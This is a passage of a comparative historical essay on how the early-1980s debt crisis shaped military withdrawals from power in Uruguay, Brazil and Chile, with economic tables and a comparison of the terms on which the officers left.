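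A year later the officers accepted far less. General Hugo Medina had become commander of the army in 1984. He belonged to a group that Rial calls the professionals, who cared more about the armed forces than about governing. Álvarez led the officers who wanted to keep ruling. Many of the professionals were strongly right-wing, but they were more willing to compromise than his group was. In July 1984 Medina said he wanted the army to come out of the transition well.

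The professionals and the Colorados shared an interest in stopping Ferreira. In the primaries, many supporters of the Frente Amplio, the banned coalition of the left, had voted for Ferreira's faction because they had no candidates of their own. If the Frente could run, the Blancos would lose those votes. Ferreira returned from exile in June 1984, and the military jailed him. In August the three service commanders reached an agreement with the Colorados, the Frente and the Civic Union at the Naval Club in Montevideo. The Blancos bitterly opposed the agreement, and Álvarez opposed it more or less openly.

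| | Draft constitution, 1980 | Naval Club agreement, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Military body with power to overrule elected institutions | Advisory body, for a transitional year |
| Presidential election | One candidate, agreed between Colorados and Blancos | Competing candidates, but not Ferreira |
| The left | Illegal | Frente Amplio could run, but not its leader, Líber Seregni |

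The officers also agreed to review the cases of prisoners who had served at least half their sentences. *Uruguay's Elections*, an article on the vote that followed, puts their number at 300 to 400 of the remaining 700 political prisoners.

### What the military still obtained

Gillespie reports that the officers had to abandon their demands, apart from Ferreira's exclusion and some temporary rules on military promotions. But excluding Ferreira helped them. In the November 1984 election the Blancos' share fell to 35 percent, from 49 percent in the 1982 primaries, while the Frente won 21 percent. The Colorados won with 41 percent, almost exactly their 1982 share. Their candidate, Julio María Sanguinetti, whom most of the officers preferred, became president in March 1985.

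The written agreement did not mention trials for torture and other crimes. Officers disagreed in public about whether they should face trial, and *Uruguay's Elections* quotes the navy commander saying that those who made mistakes "must answer to the judiciary". When courts began to summon officers, the army made clear that they would not appear. In December 1986 Congress passed a law that ended most prosecutions. Opponents forced a referendum, and in April 1989 voters upheld the law by 57 to 43 percent, according to *Uruguay, Plebiscites*.

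Uruguay's officers failed to secure the reserved powers they wanted but escaped punishment, whereas Argentina's former junta leaders went to prison. Both militaries left power during a severe economic crisis, but Uruguay's, unlike Argentina's, had not lost a war. Despite the military's economic failure, its elected successors still had to take the possibility of disobedience seriously.

### How much did the crash change?

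Many accounts explain the transition without reference to the economy. Katz's *No Higher Law* (2024) treats the plebiscite as the trigger for the return to democracy. Rial credits the strength of the old parties, which had kept their voters through years of enforced silence, and the officers' wish to protect their institution. He says economic changes had no influence on the opening. However, he states that he is studying political actors and treating politics as largely independent of economics, so this claim is as much an assumption as a finding. He also concedes that the regime had come to look less competent and that business groups had grown more critical.

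The dates support Rial on the decision to leave, since the officers set the handover for March 1985 before the crash and kept to that date. Gillespie reports Gonzalez's view that the crisis sped up the transition from 1982 by eroding the regime's support. The crisis cannot have brought the final date forward, but it may have prevented a postponement. Álvarez apparently wanted to remain in office, and he would have had a better case for delay if the economy had been growing.

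The crisis more plausibly affected the terms of the transition, but only indirectly. The generals refused to compromise in mid-1983 even though the economy was already in deep recession. Over the next year the protests grew, Medina took command and the election deadline came closer. The officers had also lost two votes, so they could hardly threaten to impose a constitution on their own. The collapse of Argentina's military government encouraged the Uruguayan opposition, but the prosecutions that followed gave officers in Montevideo a reason to hold out for guarantees.

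The slump made the protests larger and left the officers with few allies and no record they could defend. As a result, they probably had to give up some of the powers they were still demanding in 1983. A recovery might have let them bargain harder, but it might not have won over the public, since they had lost the plebiscite during a boom.

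## Brazil, 1974–1985

Brazil's generals began to relax their rule in 1974, after the economy had grown by an average of more than 10 percent a year for six years. The recession began in 1981, too late to explain that decision, but it may have hastened the military's departure or changed who took over and what the officers kept.

### An opening planned in prosperity

General Ernesto Geisel became president in March 1974 and promised a "slow, gradual and secure" relaxation of military rule. His predecessor, General Emílio Médici, had governed during the years of fastest economic growth and worst repression under the military. A 1968 decree known as AI-5 suspended habeas corpus in national security cases, so suspects could be held indefinitely without a judge's review. The security services tortured prisoners on a large scale and killed some of them.

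The idea of a political opening predated Geisel's presidency. Pereira (2021), in *Samuel P. Huntington, Brazilian ‘Decompression’ and Democracy*, describes an October 1972 meeting at which Médici's chief of staff, José Leitão de Abreu, asked the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington how an authoritarian regime could "decompress". Leitão hoped to become president himself and thought a return to more normal politics would favor a civilian candidate. Oil prices did not jump until a year later, so fear of an economic crisis can hardly have prompted his interest.

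Huntington advised the government to build a dominant party like Mexico's and to restore civil rights last. In a private note on Brazil, he wrote, "Don't expect to elect the President." Geisel and his closest adviser, General Golbery do Couto e Silva, restored some rights first and never created a dominant party. But they agreed with Huntington that an opening should make the regime more stable, and they had no plan to let the opposition govern.

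Geisel probably began the opening partly to gain control over the security services. The units that had hunted left-wing guerrillas often acted outside the normal chain of command, and by 1974 few guerrillas remained. In January 1976, after a second prisoner in three months died in army custody in São Paulo, Geisel dismissed the general in charge of the region. In October 1977 he dismissed his army minister, Sylvio Frota, whom hardliners wanted as the next president. The dismissals restored Geisel's authority over the army but also removed his rivals, so some historians see the opening mainly as one military faction's victory over another. Geisel belonged to the circle of Humberto Castelo Branco, the first president after the 1964 coup. Many in that circle thought the army should not govern indefinitely.

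Geisel also had reason to worry about army unity. Choosing a new president had divided the officers in 1966 and 1969, and predictable succession rules would help keep such disputes out of the army.

The officers were willing to risk elections because they expected to win. Hagopian and Mainwaring point out in *Democracy in Brazil* (1987) that Brazil's military government was the only one in South America to build a party that could compete in partly free elections. Prosperity helped that party, ARENA, later the PDS. According to *Geisel, Figueiredo, and the liberalization of the authoritarian regime in Brazil (1974-1985)* (2005), the leaders hoped that winning elections would make the regime more legitimate. They planned to pass the government to reliable civilians from their party, who would protect the armed forces' interests.

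If this is right, a strong economy contributed to the opening by making the officers confident enough to allow more political competition, which is the opposite of what a crisis theory predicts. But growth alone cannot explain the opening, because it had been even faster under Médici, who did not relax the repression.

The officers were too confident. In November 1974 the legal opposition party, the MDB, won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake, in a year when output grew by 8 percent. In April 1977 Geisel closed Congress for two weeks and decreed new rules that ended direct elections for a third of the senators. But he did not abandon the opening. AI-5 lapsed in January 1979, and later that year his successor, General João Figueiredo, issued an amnesty and allowed new parties to form, which Golbery expected to divide the opposition. By the end of 1979 Brazil had gone through much of its liberalization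 without a year of recession.

### Growth on borrowed money

Brazil imported most of its oil, so the price rise of 1973–74 could have ended the boom. Geisel's government chose to borrow dollars to keep the economy growing. Its development plan for 1975–79 put money into domestic oil, ethanol, nuclear power and heavy industry. Ayres, Garcia and colleagues show in *The History of Brazil* that investment by state enterprises rose from 2.2 percent of GDP a year in 1960–72 to 4.7 percent in 1973–80. By 1981 these enterprises owed 72 percent of the public sector's foreign debt.

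Some of the investment paid off. Industrial goods made up 56.5 percent of Brazil's exports in 1980, up from 20.2 percent in 1968. But most of the debt carried variable interest rates, and the country was still importing oil when its price rose steeply again in 1979.

| | Output growth, percent | Inflation, percent | External debt, $ billion | Net interest, percent of exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
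| 1974 | 8.2 | 35 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| 1975 | 5.2 | 29 | 22.2 | 17.2 |
| 1976 | 10.3 | 46 | 28.7 | 18.5 |
| 1977 | 4.9 | 39 | 34.9 | 17.4 |
| 1978 | 5.0 | 41 | 47.8 | 21.2 |
| 1979 | 6.8 | 77 | 53.9 | 27.5 |
| 1980 | 9.2 | 110 | 60.8 | 31.4 |
| 1981 | −4.3 | 95 | 71.8 | 39.3 |
| 1982 | 0.8 | 100 | 83.3 | 56.2 |
| 1983 | −2.9 | 211 | 91.6 | 43.6 |
| 1984 | 5.4 | 224 | 99.8 | 37.8 |
| 1985 | 7.8 | 235 | 103.1 | 37.5 |

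The debt and interest figures come from Hagopian and Mainwaring, and the output growth figures come from Brazil's national accounts. Inflation is the December-to-December rise in the general price index.

Figueiredo's planning minister, Antônio Delfim Netto, at first tried to keep the boom going by holding interest rates well below inflation. By 1981 the government had changed course, cutting credit and making imports more expensive to reduce the country's need for foreign loans, and output fell by more than 4 percent. In 1982 interest payments alone took more than half of Brazil's export earnings. After Mexico stopped paying its foreign debt that year, banks stopped lending to Brazil as well.

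Brazil held congressional and state elections on 15 November 1982. The government waited until afterward to announce that it would turn to the IMF, so voters had felt the recession but not yet the Fund's program. More austerity followed in 1983, and in February the government raised the price of the dollar by 30 percent in a single step. Hagopian and Mainwaring put the fall in income per head between 1981 and 1983 at about 15 percent, while the national accounts imply a slightly smaller fall.

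Brazil was too large a debtor for the banks to ignore, but its size gave it only limited relief. Haggard and Kaufman report that large debtors rescheduling their bank loans paid an average of 1.41 percentage points above LIBOR, while small debtors paid 1.82. Even if that difference had applied to its entire debt in 1983, Brazil would have saved less than $400 million a year, compared with net interest payments of $9.6 billion that year.

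### Why inflation doubled and stayed there

Brazilian inflation rose in steps, from around 40 percent in the late 1970s to around 100 percent from 1980 to 1982 and above 200 percent from 1983. Ayres and colleagues note that the government's deficits were modest for such high inflation. One of their explanations is indexation, the automatic adjustment of wages, rents and bonds for past inflation.

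If prices doubled last year and the law gives every worker a matching 100 percent raise, employers' costs double and they double their prices again. Inflation stays at 100 percent without any new cause. If a devaluation then adds 30 points, inflation rises to 130 percent and stays there, because workers get a 130 percent raise at the next adjustment. In a country without such a law, the same devaluation would have raised prices only once.

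Indexation can keep inflation going only if the money supply grows as fast as prices. In Brazil it did, partly because the Bank of Brazil, a state-owned commercial bank, could draw on an account at the central bank whenever the government wanted it to lend more, and the central bank had to create the money. Many economists at the time concluded that Brazil could stop inflation by breaking the cycle of indexation, and paid less attention to the deficit. The civilian government acted on this view in 1986 by freezing prices, with only brief success.

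Indexation partly protected savers who held indexed bonds, while workers' real wages fell between pay adjustments. High inflation therefore did less immediate harm to some of the regime's wealthier supporters than the same rate would have done to their counterparts in Argentina.

### Critics in business and in the factories

Brazilian business owners began to criticize the regime while the economy was growing. From the mid-1970s many complained that the state had taken over too much of the economy. State enterprises had more than doubled their investment as a share of output, and private firms had to compete with them for credit or depend on them for orders. Technocrats made the main decisions without consulting the firms affected. Output grew by 5 percent in 1978, and in June of that year eight prominent industrialists, including Antônio Ermírio de Moraes and former industry minister Severo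 Gomes, published a manifesto calling for democracy.

Brazilian business owners began criticizing the government several years before the recession, which fits badly with the expectation that a crisis turns business against authoritarian rulers. They were complaining about who controlled the economy, and the boom had made the complaint worse by enlarging the state. Criticism was also safer under Geisel than it had been under Médici, so the political opening probably encouraged it. The recession later gave more firms a reason to join in. Machinery makers had expanded to supply the government's big projects and lost orders when it cut them, and firms of every kind faced high interest rates. Even so, many owners would have been content with a more sympathetic president from the government's own party.

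Workers had also started to organize before the slump. Metalworkers in the industrial suburbs of São Paulo went on strike in 1978, 1979 and 1980, led by Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who later became president. One of their grievances was that the government had held down their raises by understating inflation in 1973. Pitts's *Until the Storm Passes* emphasizes how politicians responded. In 1964 most of them had supported or accepted a coup against popular demands, but in 1980 opposition politicians defended the strikers from the police, and most of the regime's allies were reluctant to criticize them.

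Hardline officers meanwhile tried to stop the opening. On the night of 30 April 1981, two soldiers took a bomb to a May Day event at Riocentro, a convention center in Rio de Janeiro, planning to blame the left for the explosion. The bomb went off in their car, killing one and badly injuring the other. Golbery resigned after the attack. Pereira thinks Figueiredo lost popular support because of both Riocentro and the recession.

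### The elections of November 1982

The government changed the electoral rules before the 1982 elections. A 1981 law required each voter to choose candidates from a single party for every office. The regime expected voters' loyalty to local PDS politicians to help the party's candidates for governor, an office Brazilians had not filled by direct election since 1965. A 1982 constitutional amendment changed the electoral college that would choose the next president in January 1985. Its 686 members would be the 479 deputies, the 69 senators and six delegates from the largest party in each of the 23 state assemblies. The smallest Amazonian state would send as many delegates as São Paulo, which favored the PDS because it was strongest in small, poor states.

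The PDS won 235 seats in the Chamber of Deputies and lost its majority. The opposition took ten governorships, including those of São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Minas Gerais. In São Paulo, the four opposition candidates for governor together won 77 percent of the vote. The rule requiring people to vote for a single party backfired there because those who wanted an opposition governor had to vote for opposition mayors too. The PMDB, the main successor to the MDB, went from 41 mayors in the state to more than 300.

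The PDS very likely lost votes in the 1982 election because of the recession, but the opposition had been strong in the big cities since 1974. The election was also Brazilian voters' first chance in 17 years to choose new governors. Comparing results across states would not easily separate the effect of the recession from that of these older loyalties.

The new rules still gave the PDS a lead of about 30 votes in the electoral college. Because each defection would take a vote from one candidate and give it to the other, 16 would have been enough to elect an opponent. Politicians at the time used a higher estimate, but it was still only 29.

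Losing the governorships did more immediate damage to the regime. Governors commanded the main police forces, so the government could no longer count on the police to break up demonstrations in the largest cities.

### The campaign for direct elections

In early 1983 Dante de Oliveira, a first-term PMDB deputy, proposed an amendment to let voters choose Figueiredo's successor directly. The opposition parties held their first joint rally for it in São Paulo in November, and about 15,000 people came. In their flyer, the parties also complained about unemployment, falling wages and the IMF's austerity measures. In January 1984 some 50,000 people gathered in Curitiba, and two weeks later at least 300,000 gathered in São Paulo, where Governor Franco Montoro had made public transportation free for the day. On 16 April 1.5 million people marched in São Paulo, by Pitts' account. In one poll 83 percent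 of Brazilians, and 75 percent of PDS supporters, favored direct elections.

Unemployment and lost wages gave people reasons to join the campaign, but organization better explains why the crowds grew a hundredfold in under five months, even as the economy was starting to recover. The opposition governors supported the campaign, neighborhood groups held mock elections, and singers, actors and a famous soccer commentator appeared on stage. A leading newspaper, the *Folha de S. Paulo*, ran editorials supporting direct elections almost every day.

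The amendment needed two-thirds of the Chamber, or 320 votes, so at least 76 PDS deputies would have had to support it even if every opposition deputy did. On 25 April it received 298 votes, 22 too few. More than 50 PDS deputies voted for it against their own government, but more than a hundred deputies stayed away. Passing the Chamber might not have been enough, because the amendment would then have gone to the Senate, where the PDS had a comfortable majority.

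### How the government party split

The defeat left the choice of president to the electoral college and made the PDS nomination decisive. In earlier successions the outgoing general had usually picked his successor, and the party had accepted his choice. Figueiredo wanted to hand power to a civilian but could not settle on one. He was tired and had serious heart trouble, and in December 1983 he had told the party to choose for itself.

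There were three main contenders. Paulo Maluf, a former governor of São Paulo, had entered Congress with the most votes any deputy had ever received, and he courted the electors one by one. Figueiredo considered him corrupt. Vice President Aureliano Chaves had won praise as acting president while Figueiredo had heart surgery in the United States, and Figueiredo resented him for it. The third was Mario Andreazza, the interior minister and an army colonel. Tancredo Neves, the moderate PMDB governor of Minas Gerais, predicted that the contest would be "like a fight with sickles in a dark room".

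In June 1984, when Maluf looked likely to win the nomination, senior PDS politicians began to leave, including Chaves and the party's president, José Sarney. They formed the Liberal Front, later the PFL, and promised to support Neves in the electoral college. The PDS nominated Maluf in August. On 15 January 1985 Neves beat him by 480 votes to 180.

Hagopian and Mainwaring see the defections partly as a response to public anger, which the recession had increased, but they think Maluf's nomination triggered them. PDS politicians had practical reasons to fear defeat, because Brazilian parties depended heavily on jobs and public money to keep their supporters. In São Paulo, PDS mayors worried about losing state funds had already begun switching to the PMDB. The recession and the rallies made ties to Figueiredo's government less attractive, and the party's majority in the electoral college was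 so narrow that a small group of defectors could choose the president.

However, the PDS probably could have won with another candidate. Chaves was popular, he had endorsed direct elections, and polls suggested he could win one. If Figueiredo had backed him early, Neves would have found it much harder to attract defectors. The party split after output had begun to grow again, but the recovery did not save it, perhaps because few people had benefited yet. Output in 1984 was still about 1 percent below its 1980 level, while the population had grown by roughly 9 percent.

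Pitts concludes that popular protest was not enough to bring down the regime, which fell only when politicians also turned against it. The economy seems to have affected both protesters and politicians, but the politicians had other reasons to break with the regime, including personal ambition and dislike of Maluf.

### Did the recession bring the handover forward?

The recession did not shorten military rule in any obvious way. Figueiredo's six-year term ended on schedule in March 1985, and he had already decided that a civilian should succeed him. The campaign to have the next president elected directly failed, and Brazilians did not directly elect a president until 1989.

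The recession may instead have brought the opposition to power sooner. With a stronger economy, the PDS would probably have had a larger majority in the electoral college and less reason to split. A civilian from the party might then have governed for the rest of the decade, as Geisel had intended. Under this reading, the crisis had little effect on when the military left the presidency, but it made the change of government far more complete.

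*Beyond Transitions to Democracy in Latin America* (1992) argues that the debt crisis was closely related to the political turbulence that began around 1982 in five countries, including Brazil and Mexico. Comparing the two suggests that the effect of the crisis had limits, since Mexico's ruling party also faced default and recession but stayed in power until 2000. When the crisis struck Brazil, the regime had already allowed rival parties and contested elections and set a date for the next succession.

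The recession may also have made officers less willing to resist. The regime's economic record, once its main claim to legitimacy, had become a liability. But in January 1983 the army minister, Walter Pires, told a friend that, with the PDS so divided over the succession, the military might support Neves as a consensus candidate. His remark suggests that senior officers could accept a moderate opponent more than a year before the great rallies, though the recession was already severe by then.

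### What the officers kept

Neves won by making concessions. He persuaded officers not to stage a coup and accepted Sarney, who had until recently been president of the government's party, as his running mate. The PFL received ministries with large budgets, such as the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of Mines and Energy. The PFL and the PMDB also divided the right to fill 15,000 lower-ranking federal jobs, state by state.

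Neves had emergency surgery on the eve of his inauguration and died in April without taking office. Sarney became president, so the opposition's victory put one of the military government's leading civilian supporters in charge. Figueiredo refused to attend the inauguration. This outcome depended on the bargain over the vice presidency and on Neves's illness, and the recession cannot explain it.

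The officers' most important protection was the amnesty of 1979, which allowed exiles to come home and also covered officials implicated in torture. Figueiredo had issued it when output was growing by almost 7 percent, and the new government left it in place. Argentina's amnesty of 1983, by contrast, barely outlasted military rule. The difference supports Haggard and Kaufman's view that rulers get better terms in good economic times, although in Brazil the economy of 1979 mattered rather than that of 1985.

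The military also kept considerable influence over the new government. In 1987 six of the 26 cabinet ministers were active-duty officers, and Hagopian and Mainwaring thought the armed forces could still veto important social policies and political rules. *Transitions to Democracy*, Mainwaring and Eduardo Viola's paper comparing Brazil with Argentina, calls the Brazilian case a "limited and unfinished transition initiated from above".

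Brazil's officers left power on stronger terms than Haggard and Kaufman would expect from a crisis transition. They kept their amnesty and much of their influence, but the crisis took away their control over who would govern next. Since 1974 they had wanted a successor from their own party whom they could trust to run a restricted democracy. Politicians from the old regime had supplied the votes to defeat it, so the new government had little freedom to challenge the interests that had supported military rule.

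## Chile, 1982–1990: a military government that survived the crisis

Chile's output fell by about 15 percent between 1981 and 1983, yet General Augusto Pinochet governed until March 1990. He lost a plebiscite in October 1988, a year when the economy grew by more than 7 percent. Chile's experience suggests that a severe slump was not enough by itself to end military rule.

### A fixed dollar and private debts

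Pinochet took power in September 1973 by overthrowing Salvador Allende, an elected socialist president. His economists freed prices, sold state companies, cut most import tariffs to 10 percent and brought the budget under control. Caputo and Saravia, in *The History of Chile*, find budget surpluses averaging 4.1 percent of GDP from 1979 to 1981, so government overspending did not cause the crisis that followed.

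Inflation was harder to bring down. Chile introduced a tablita in 1978 and fixed the dollar at 39 pesos in June 1979, but the law still required employers to raise wages in line with past inflation. If prices rose by 30 percent last year and rise by only 10 percent this year, workers get a 30 percent raise, which increases their real pay by 18 percent. An exporter's wage bill also rises by 30 percent in dollars, because the price of the dollar has not changed. The exporter therefore loses more competitiveness when the policy reduces inflation faster.

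Meanwhile, poorly supervised banks were borrowing dollars abroad and lending them to Chilean firms and families. Private foreign debt rose from 10.5 percent of GDP in 1975 to 41.8 percent in 1982, while the government's own foreign debt fell by half. By 1981 the current account deficit was 14 percent of GDP.

Then copper prices fell and foreign interest rates rose. *Continuity, Change, and the Political Economy of Transition in Chile* (Laban and Larrain, 1995) blames officials for trusting in "automatic adjustment", in which recession would quickly bring costs down without government action. That was unlikely while the law prevented wages from falling. In June 1982 the government gave up the fixed exchange rate, and within three months the dollar cost 63 pesos. Many borrowers could not repay their dollar loans, and by early 1983 regulators had taken over several banks, including the two largest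 private ones.

### How deep the slump was

Laban and Larrain put the fall in Chile's output at 14.1 percent in 1982 and a further 0.7 percent in 1983, while Caputo and Saravia give 11 percent for 1982. Even the lower figure exceeds Uruguay's 9.4 percent fall that year, the largest in a single year in any of the four countries whose militaries left power. Over the whole recession, Uruguay lost about as much output as Chile, but over one more year. Argentina lost about 11 percent and Brazil about 6 percent, while Bolivia's output fell by roughly 4 percent in the year its military left power.

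The government's emergency work schemes, which paid very low wages for jobs such as sweeping streets, made unemployment look lower than it was. Laban and Larrain count people on the schemes as unemployed and get a rate of 26.4 percent in 1982 and 30.4 percent in 1983. Caputo and Saravia don't count them, and put the 1982 rate at nearly 20 percent. The difference suggests that about one worker in fifteen was on a scheme that year. In Montevideo, by comparison, unemployment reached about 15 percent.

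Chile's crisis was milder in one respect, inflation, which was 23 percent in 1983, compared with over 200 percent in Brazil and Bolivia and over 300 percent in Argentina. Chileans who kept their jobs lost about a tenth of their real pay that year, much less than Bolivians had lost in 1982.

### Protest, an opening and a state of siege

On 11 May 1983 Rodolfo Seguel, the leader of the copper workers' union, called a national day of protest. Some schools reported that more than 70 percent of pupils stayed away, and shop sales fell by about as much, according to Sojourners, an American Christian magazine. People also banged pots and pans, as middle-class women had done against Allende in 1971. People in middle-class neighborhoods joined in, which was a bad sign for Pinochet.

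After a second protest in June, Pinochet told his governors that he had been tolerant for two days and added, "That is it, gentlemen." The Press' *Chile clamp defied* (1983) reported that he threatened future organizers with prosecution, internal exile or expulsion. The monthly protests continued anyway.

On 10 August Pinochet appointed a new cabinet with Sergio Onofre Jarpa, a conservative civilian politician, as interior minister. According to a United Nations report, Jarpa's stated aims included talks with the opposition and a full democracy. The next day the government sent 18,000 soldiers into Santiago to contain the fourth protest, and more than 20 people died. Jarpa nevertheless let thousands of exiles return and lifted a state of emergency that had lasted ten years. He also opened talks with the Democratic Alliance, a new coalition of center-left parties.

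The Alliance demanded Pinochet's immediate resignation, which Jarpa could not deliver. According to Revilla, turnout fell at the October protests, and the opposition then suspended them until March 1984, hoping the talks would succeed. The talks failed, the protests resumed, and on 6 November Pinochet declared a state of siege. When opposition leaders began singing the national anthem in Santiago's main square three weeks later, police charged with batons and water cannons, The New York Review of Books reported.

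The protests began before the government made any concession, and they probably forced it to attempt an opening. In this respect they fit Haggard and Kaufman's account better than most of the protests in neighboring countries do. Zapata argues in *Crisis económica y movilización social en Chile (1981-1984)* that the slump also helped cause them. But the opening lasted only as long as Pinochet wanted it to. The protests spread from unions to the middle class, but by 1985 they were mostly confined to the shantytowns, according to the Library of Congress' *The Crisis of 1982 and the Erosion of Military Rule*.

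### Why the army stayed loyal

In Spooner's *Pinochet Under Siege*, a diplomat in Santiago speculated in 1983 that the army might remove Pinochet by simply announcing that he could no longer carry out his duties and that another general was taking over. Argentina's junta had removed Viola in much this way in 1981, but no one removed Pinochet like this.

Pinochet was president and commander of the army, and he decided which colonels became generals and which generals retired. By 1983 most of the army's generals owed their rank to him. Officers held more cabinet posts than officers did in Argentina or Brazil, but Pinochet appointed them and could dismiss them. Unlike Uruguay's generals, they did not govern as a group.

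Pinochet had also removed his most serious rival, General Gustavo Leigh, in July 1978, a year in which the economy grew by 8 percent. Leigh, the air force commander and a member of the original junta, had called for a swift return to democracy. Most of the air force's generals left with him. When the slump came four years later, no senior commander was in a position to lead the discontented.

The 1980 constitution also gave the officers less to quarrel about. It kept Pinochet in office until 1989 and required the service commanders to propose a candidate for the next term, whom voters would accept or reject. The choice of a new president had worsened the run on the peso in Argentina and was about to split the government party in Brazil, but Chile would not face the question until 1988. Officers who wanted the army out of politics knew when that might happen, and those who wanted it to stay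 could hope to win the vote.

### Why business stayed loyal

Many Chilean business owners had better reasons to abandon the government than their counterparts in Uruguay or Brazil, because its exchange-rate policy had made their debts unpayable. But under Allende the state had taken control of more than 500 firms, and the parties that had supported him still had many followers. The large Communist Party had endorsed armed resistance in 1980. Gillespie argues that the protests unintentionally frightened the upper classes into supporting Pinochet again.

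The opposition did little to reassure them. The Democratic Alliance was willing to negotiate, at least in principle, while a rival bloc that included the Communists wanted confrontation. The two blocs also disagreed about what kind of society should follow military rule.

The government also had money to spend on its allies, because it had entered the crisis with a surplus and a modest debt of its own. It sold dollars to debtors at up to 40 percent below the official price. The central bank took over bad loans worth a quarter of GDP, on condition that the banks eventually buy them back. Laban and Larrain estimate the total subsidy at about $6 billion, or 35 percent of GDP in 1986. Firms that needed cheap dollars to survive were unlikely to finance the opposition.

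Carlos Huneeus, a Chilean political scientist whose work Gillespie reviews, concludes that the crisis made such groups more dependent on the state, and that this outweighed the state having fewer resources to win them over. Truckers and small shopkeepers also received help when they threatened to join the protests. Poor people who protested could lose their places on the emergency work schemes.

Employers got changes in economic policy. The government dropped its strictest free-market ministers after business associations complained. It spent more in 1984 and raised tariffs to 35 percent. From 1985 it promoted exports by keeping the peso cheap, and it gradually cut tariffs to 15 percent. It also sold 46 companies, many of which it had taken over during the crisis, to private owners for just over $3 billion. Chilean employers thus got better policy without a new regime, which many Argentine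 businessmen could only hope for in early 1982.

This would have been much harder without foreign credit. In 1984 Chile needed foreign money to finance a current account deficit of over $2 billion, or 10.7 percent of GDP. Pinochet's government had signed an agreement with the IMF and promised to pay its foreign debts in full, and the banks rescheduled them in 1983, 1985 and 1989. García Meza's government in Bolivia had no such support, and Argentina lost it during the Falklands War.

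Chile's military government was united, but its economic policy was not competent at first. It tried five exchange-rate systems after June 1982, and the Library of Congress' *The Debt Crisis* describes its early response as hesitant. A secure ruler could also keep a bad policy too long, as had happened with the fixed exchange rate against the dollar. After 1985, however, the government could hold down wages and support exports for years without a rival faction reversing the program. This partly supports the claim that united militaries manage crises better.

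Chile shows that even a very severe crisis is not enough to end military rule. Haggard and Kaufman allow for this, because in their theory a regime's survival depends on whether business and military officers keep supporting it. In Chile most of them did, and this seems to be the main reason Pinochet stayed in power. It would be circular to infer their loyalty from his survival, but there is independent evidence that the officers were loyal, because Pinochet already controlled promotions and had removed Leigh before the slump. The evidence that business was loyal is weaker, because the government bought much of that loyalty during the crisis. It might not have been able to do so if the state had been as indebted in 1982 as Argentina's was.

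### The plebiscite

In August 1988 the commanders nominated Pinochet for another eight years. Most opposition parties had long regarded the 1980 constitution as illegitimate, but they now registered voters and campaigned for a No vote. The parties had revived during the protests, and the United States and Western Europe were pressing for a fair vote. Pinochet expected to win. Unemployment had fallen to 9 percent, and real wages rose by 6.5 percent that year.

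On 5 October about 55 percent voted No and 43 percent voted Yes. The government delayed announcing the result, but that night General Fernando Matthei, who had replaced Leigh as head of the air force, told reporters that the No side seemed to have won. The other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. They had supported him through the slump under a constitution that promised an orderly succession, and they now expected him to follow it.

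Under the 1980 constitution, Pinochet remained president for 17 months after losing the October 1988 plebiscite, while the country prepared for elections. Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat backed by a broad coalition, won the presidency in December 1989. Gillespie had called Pinochet an "insuperable obstacle" to a transition and thought it might have to wait until Pinochet died. Gillespie underestimated the constitution's timetable, which gave the opposition a way to remove Pinochet without defeating the army.

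### Did the slump decide the vote?

A defender of the crisis theory could reply that the slump did bring Pinochet down, but five years late. Some evidence supports this. Laban and Larrain's annual figures imply that real wages in 1988 were still about 7 percent lower than in 1981. The minimum wage had lost 40 percent of its real value between 1981 and 1985, and spending per person on health, housing and education had fallen by more than a fifth. Output was about 11 percent higher than before the crash, but the population had grown by roughly as much. Many voters could reasonably think that they had not benefited from the boom.

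Unemployment, however, was well below its 1981 rate of 15.6 percent, and by 1989 the poorest 40 percent of Chileans received a slightly larger share of national income than they had just before the crash. Voters had reasons besides the economy to reject Pinochet, including his government's killings and torture, and many had never supported him.

Comparing the result with the 1980 plebiscite does not settle the matter, because the 1980 vote took place without an electoral register and involved fraud. Officially, two-thirds of voters approved the constitution that year, so support for Pinochet seems to have fallen by more than 20 points, but nobody knows what a fair count would have shown.

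The 1988 result was close enough that the slump could have changed it. Pinochet would have won if six voters in a hundred had switched from No to Yes, and resentment over lost wages could easily account for that many. The slump also helped the opposition parties revive, which may have taken as many votes from him as the resentment did. But it does not explain why he had to face a vote in 1988, because the constitution already required one before the crash.

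### Terms of exit in good times and bad

Haggard and Kaufman predict that rulers who leave in good times, having managed the economy well, will secure better terms. Chile's military did better than any of the other four:

| | Economy at the handover | Protection from prosecution | Power after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia, 1982 | Slump | None that lasted; a court sentenced García Meza to 30 years in 1993 | Little |
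| Argentina, 1983 | Weak recovery, inflation above 300 percent | Amnesty of 1983, which Congress annulled within weeks | Little |
| Uruguay, 1985 | End of a long slump | No written promise, but a law of 1986 ended most prosecutions | Advisory security council for one year |
| Brazil, 1985 | Recovery, inflation above 200 percent | Amnesty of 1979 | Strong informal influence |
| Chile, 1990 | Output up by 10 percent in 1989 | Amnesty of 1978 | Extensive powers in the constitution and other laws |

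Pinochet remained commander of the army until 1998, and the elected president could not dismiss him. The armed forces received a guaranteed share of the state copper company's export revenue. The outgoing government also arranged for nine of the 47 senators to be appointed. Aylwin's coalition won 22 of the 38 elected seats, but the appointed senators left it in a minority.

The growing economy helped the officers keep these advantages. The opposition had no reason to expect that refusing to compromise would bring down the regime, so it accepted the constitution with amendments. It still won some concessions in 1989, when the two sides agreed to increase the number of elected senators from 26 and to reduce the military's weight on the National Security Council.

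The terms on which Chile's military left power predate the growth of the late 1980s, so that growth does not explain their origin. Pinochet issued the amnesty in 1978 and obtained the constitution in 1980, both during the boom before the crash. Brazil's amnesty also dates from a year of strong growth, 1979. In both countries, officers granted themselves protection while they were strong and were still strong enough to defend it when they left. The terms they secured before the crisis may therefore have mattered more than the state of the economy at the handover.

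In 1980, when both countries were in a boom, Pinochet and Uruguay's officers put similar constitutions to a vote. The Uruguayan officers lost in an honest count and accepted the result. Pinochet won a vote that lacked those safeguards, so when the slump came he already had a constitution to defend, while the Uruguayans were still trying to negotiate one. Economic conditions cannot explain this difference. The appointed senators created by Pinochet's constitution remained until 2005.

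## What the cases share and what cross-national tests find

All five military governments went through a severe slump. Four gave up power within about four years of the slump's start, while Chile's held on for nearly eight.

| | Bolivia | Argentina | Uruguay | Brazil | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opening | Late 1977, and again in 1982 | July 1982 | November 1980 | March 1974 | Constitutional timetable of 1980; brief opening in August 1983 |
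| Start of the slump | 1981 | Early 1981 | 1982 | 1981 | 1982 |
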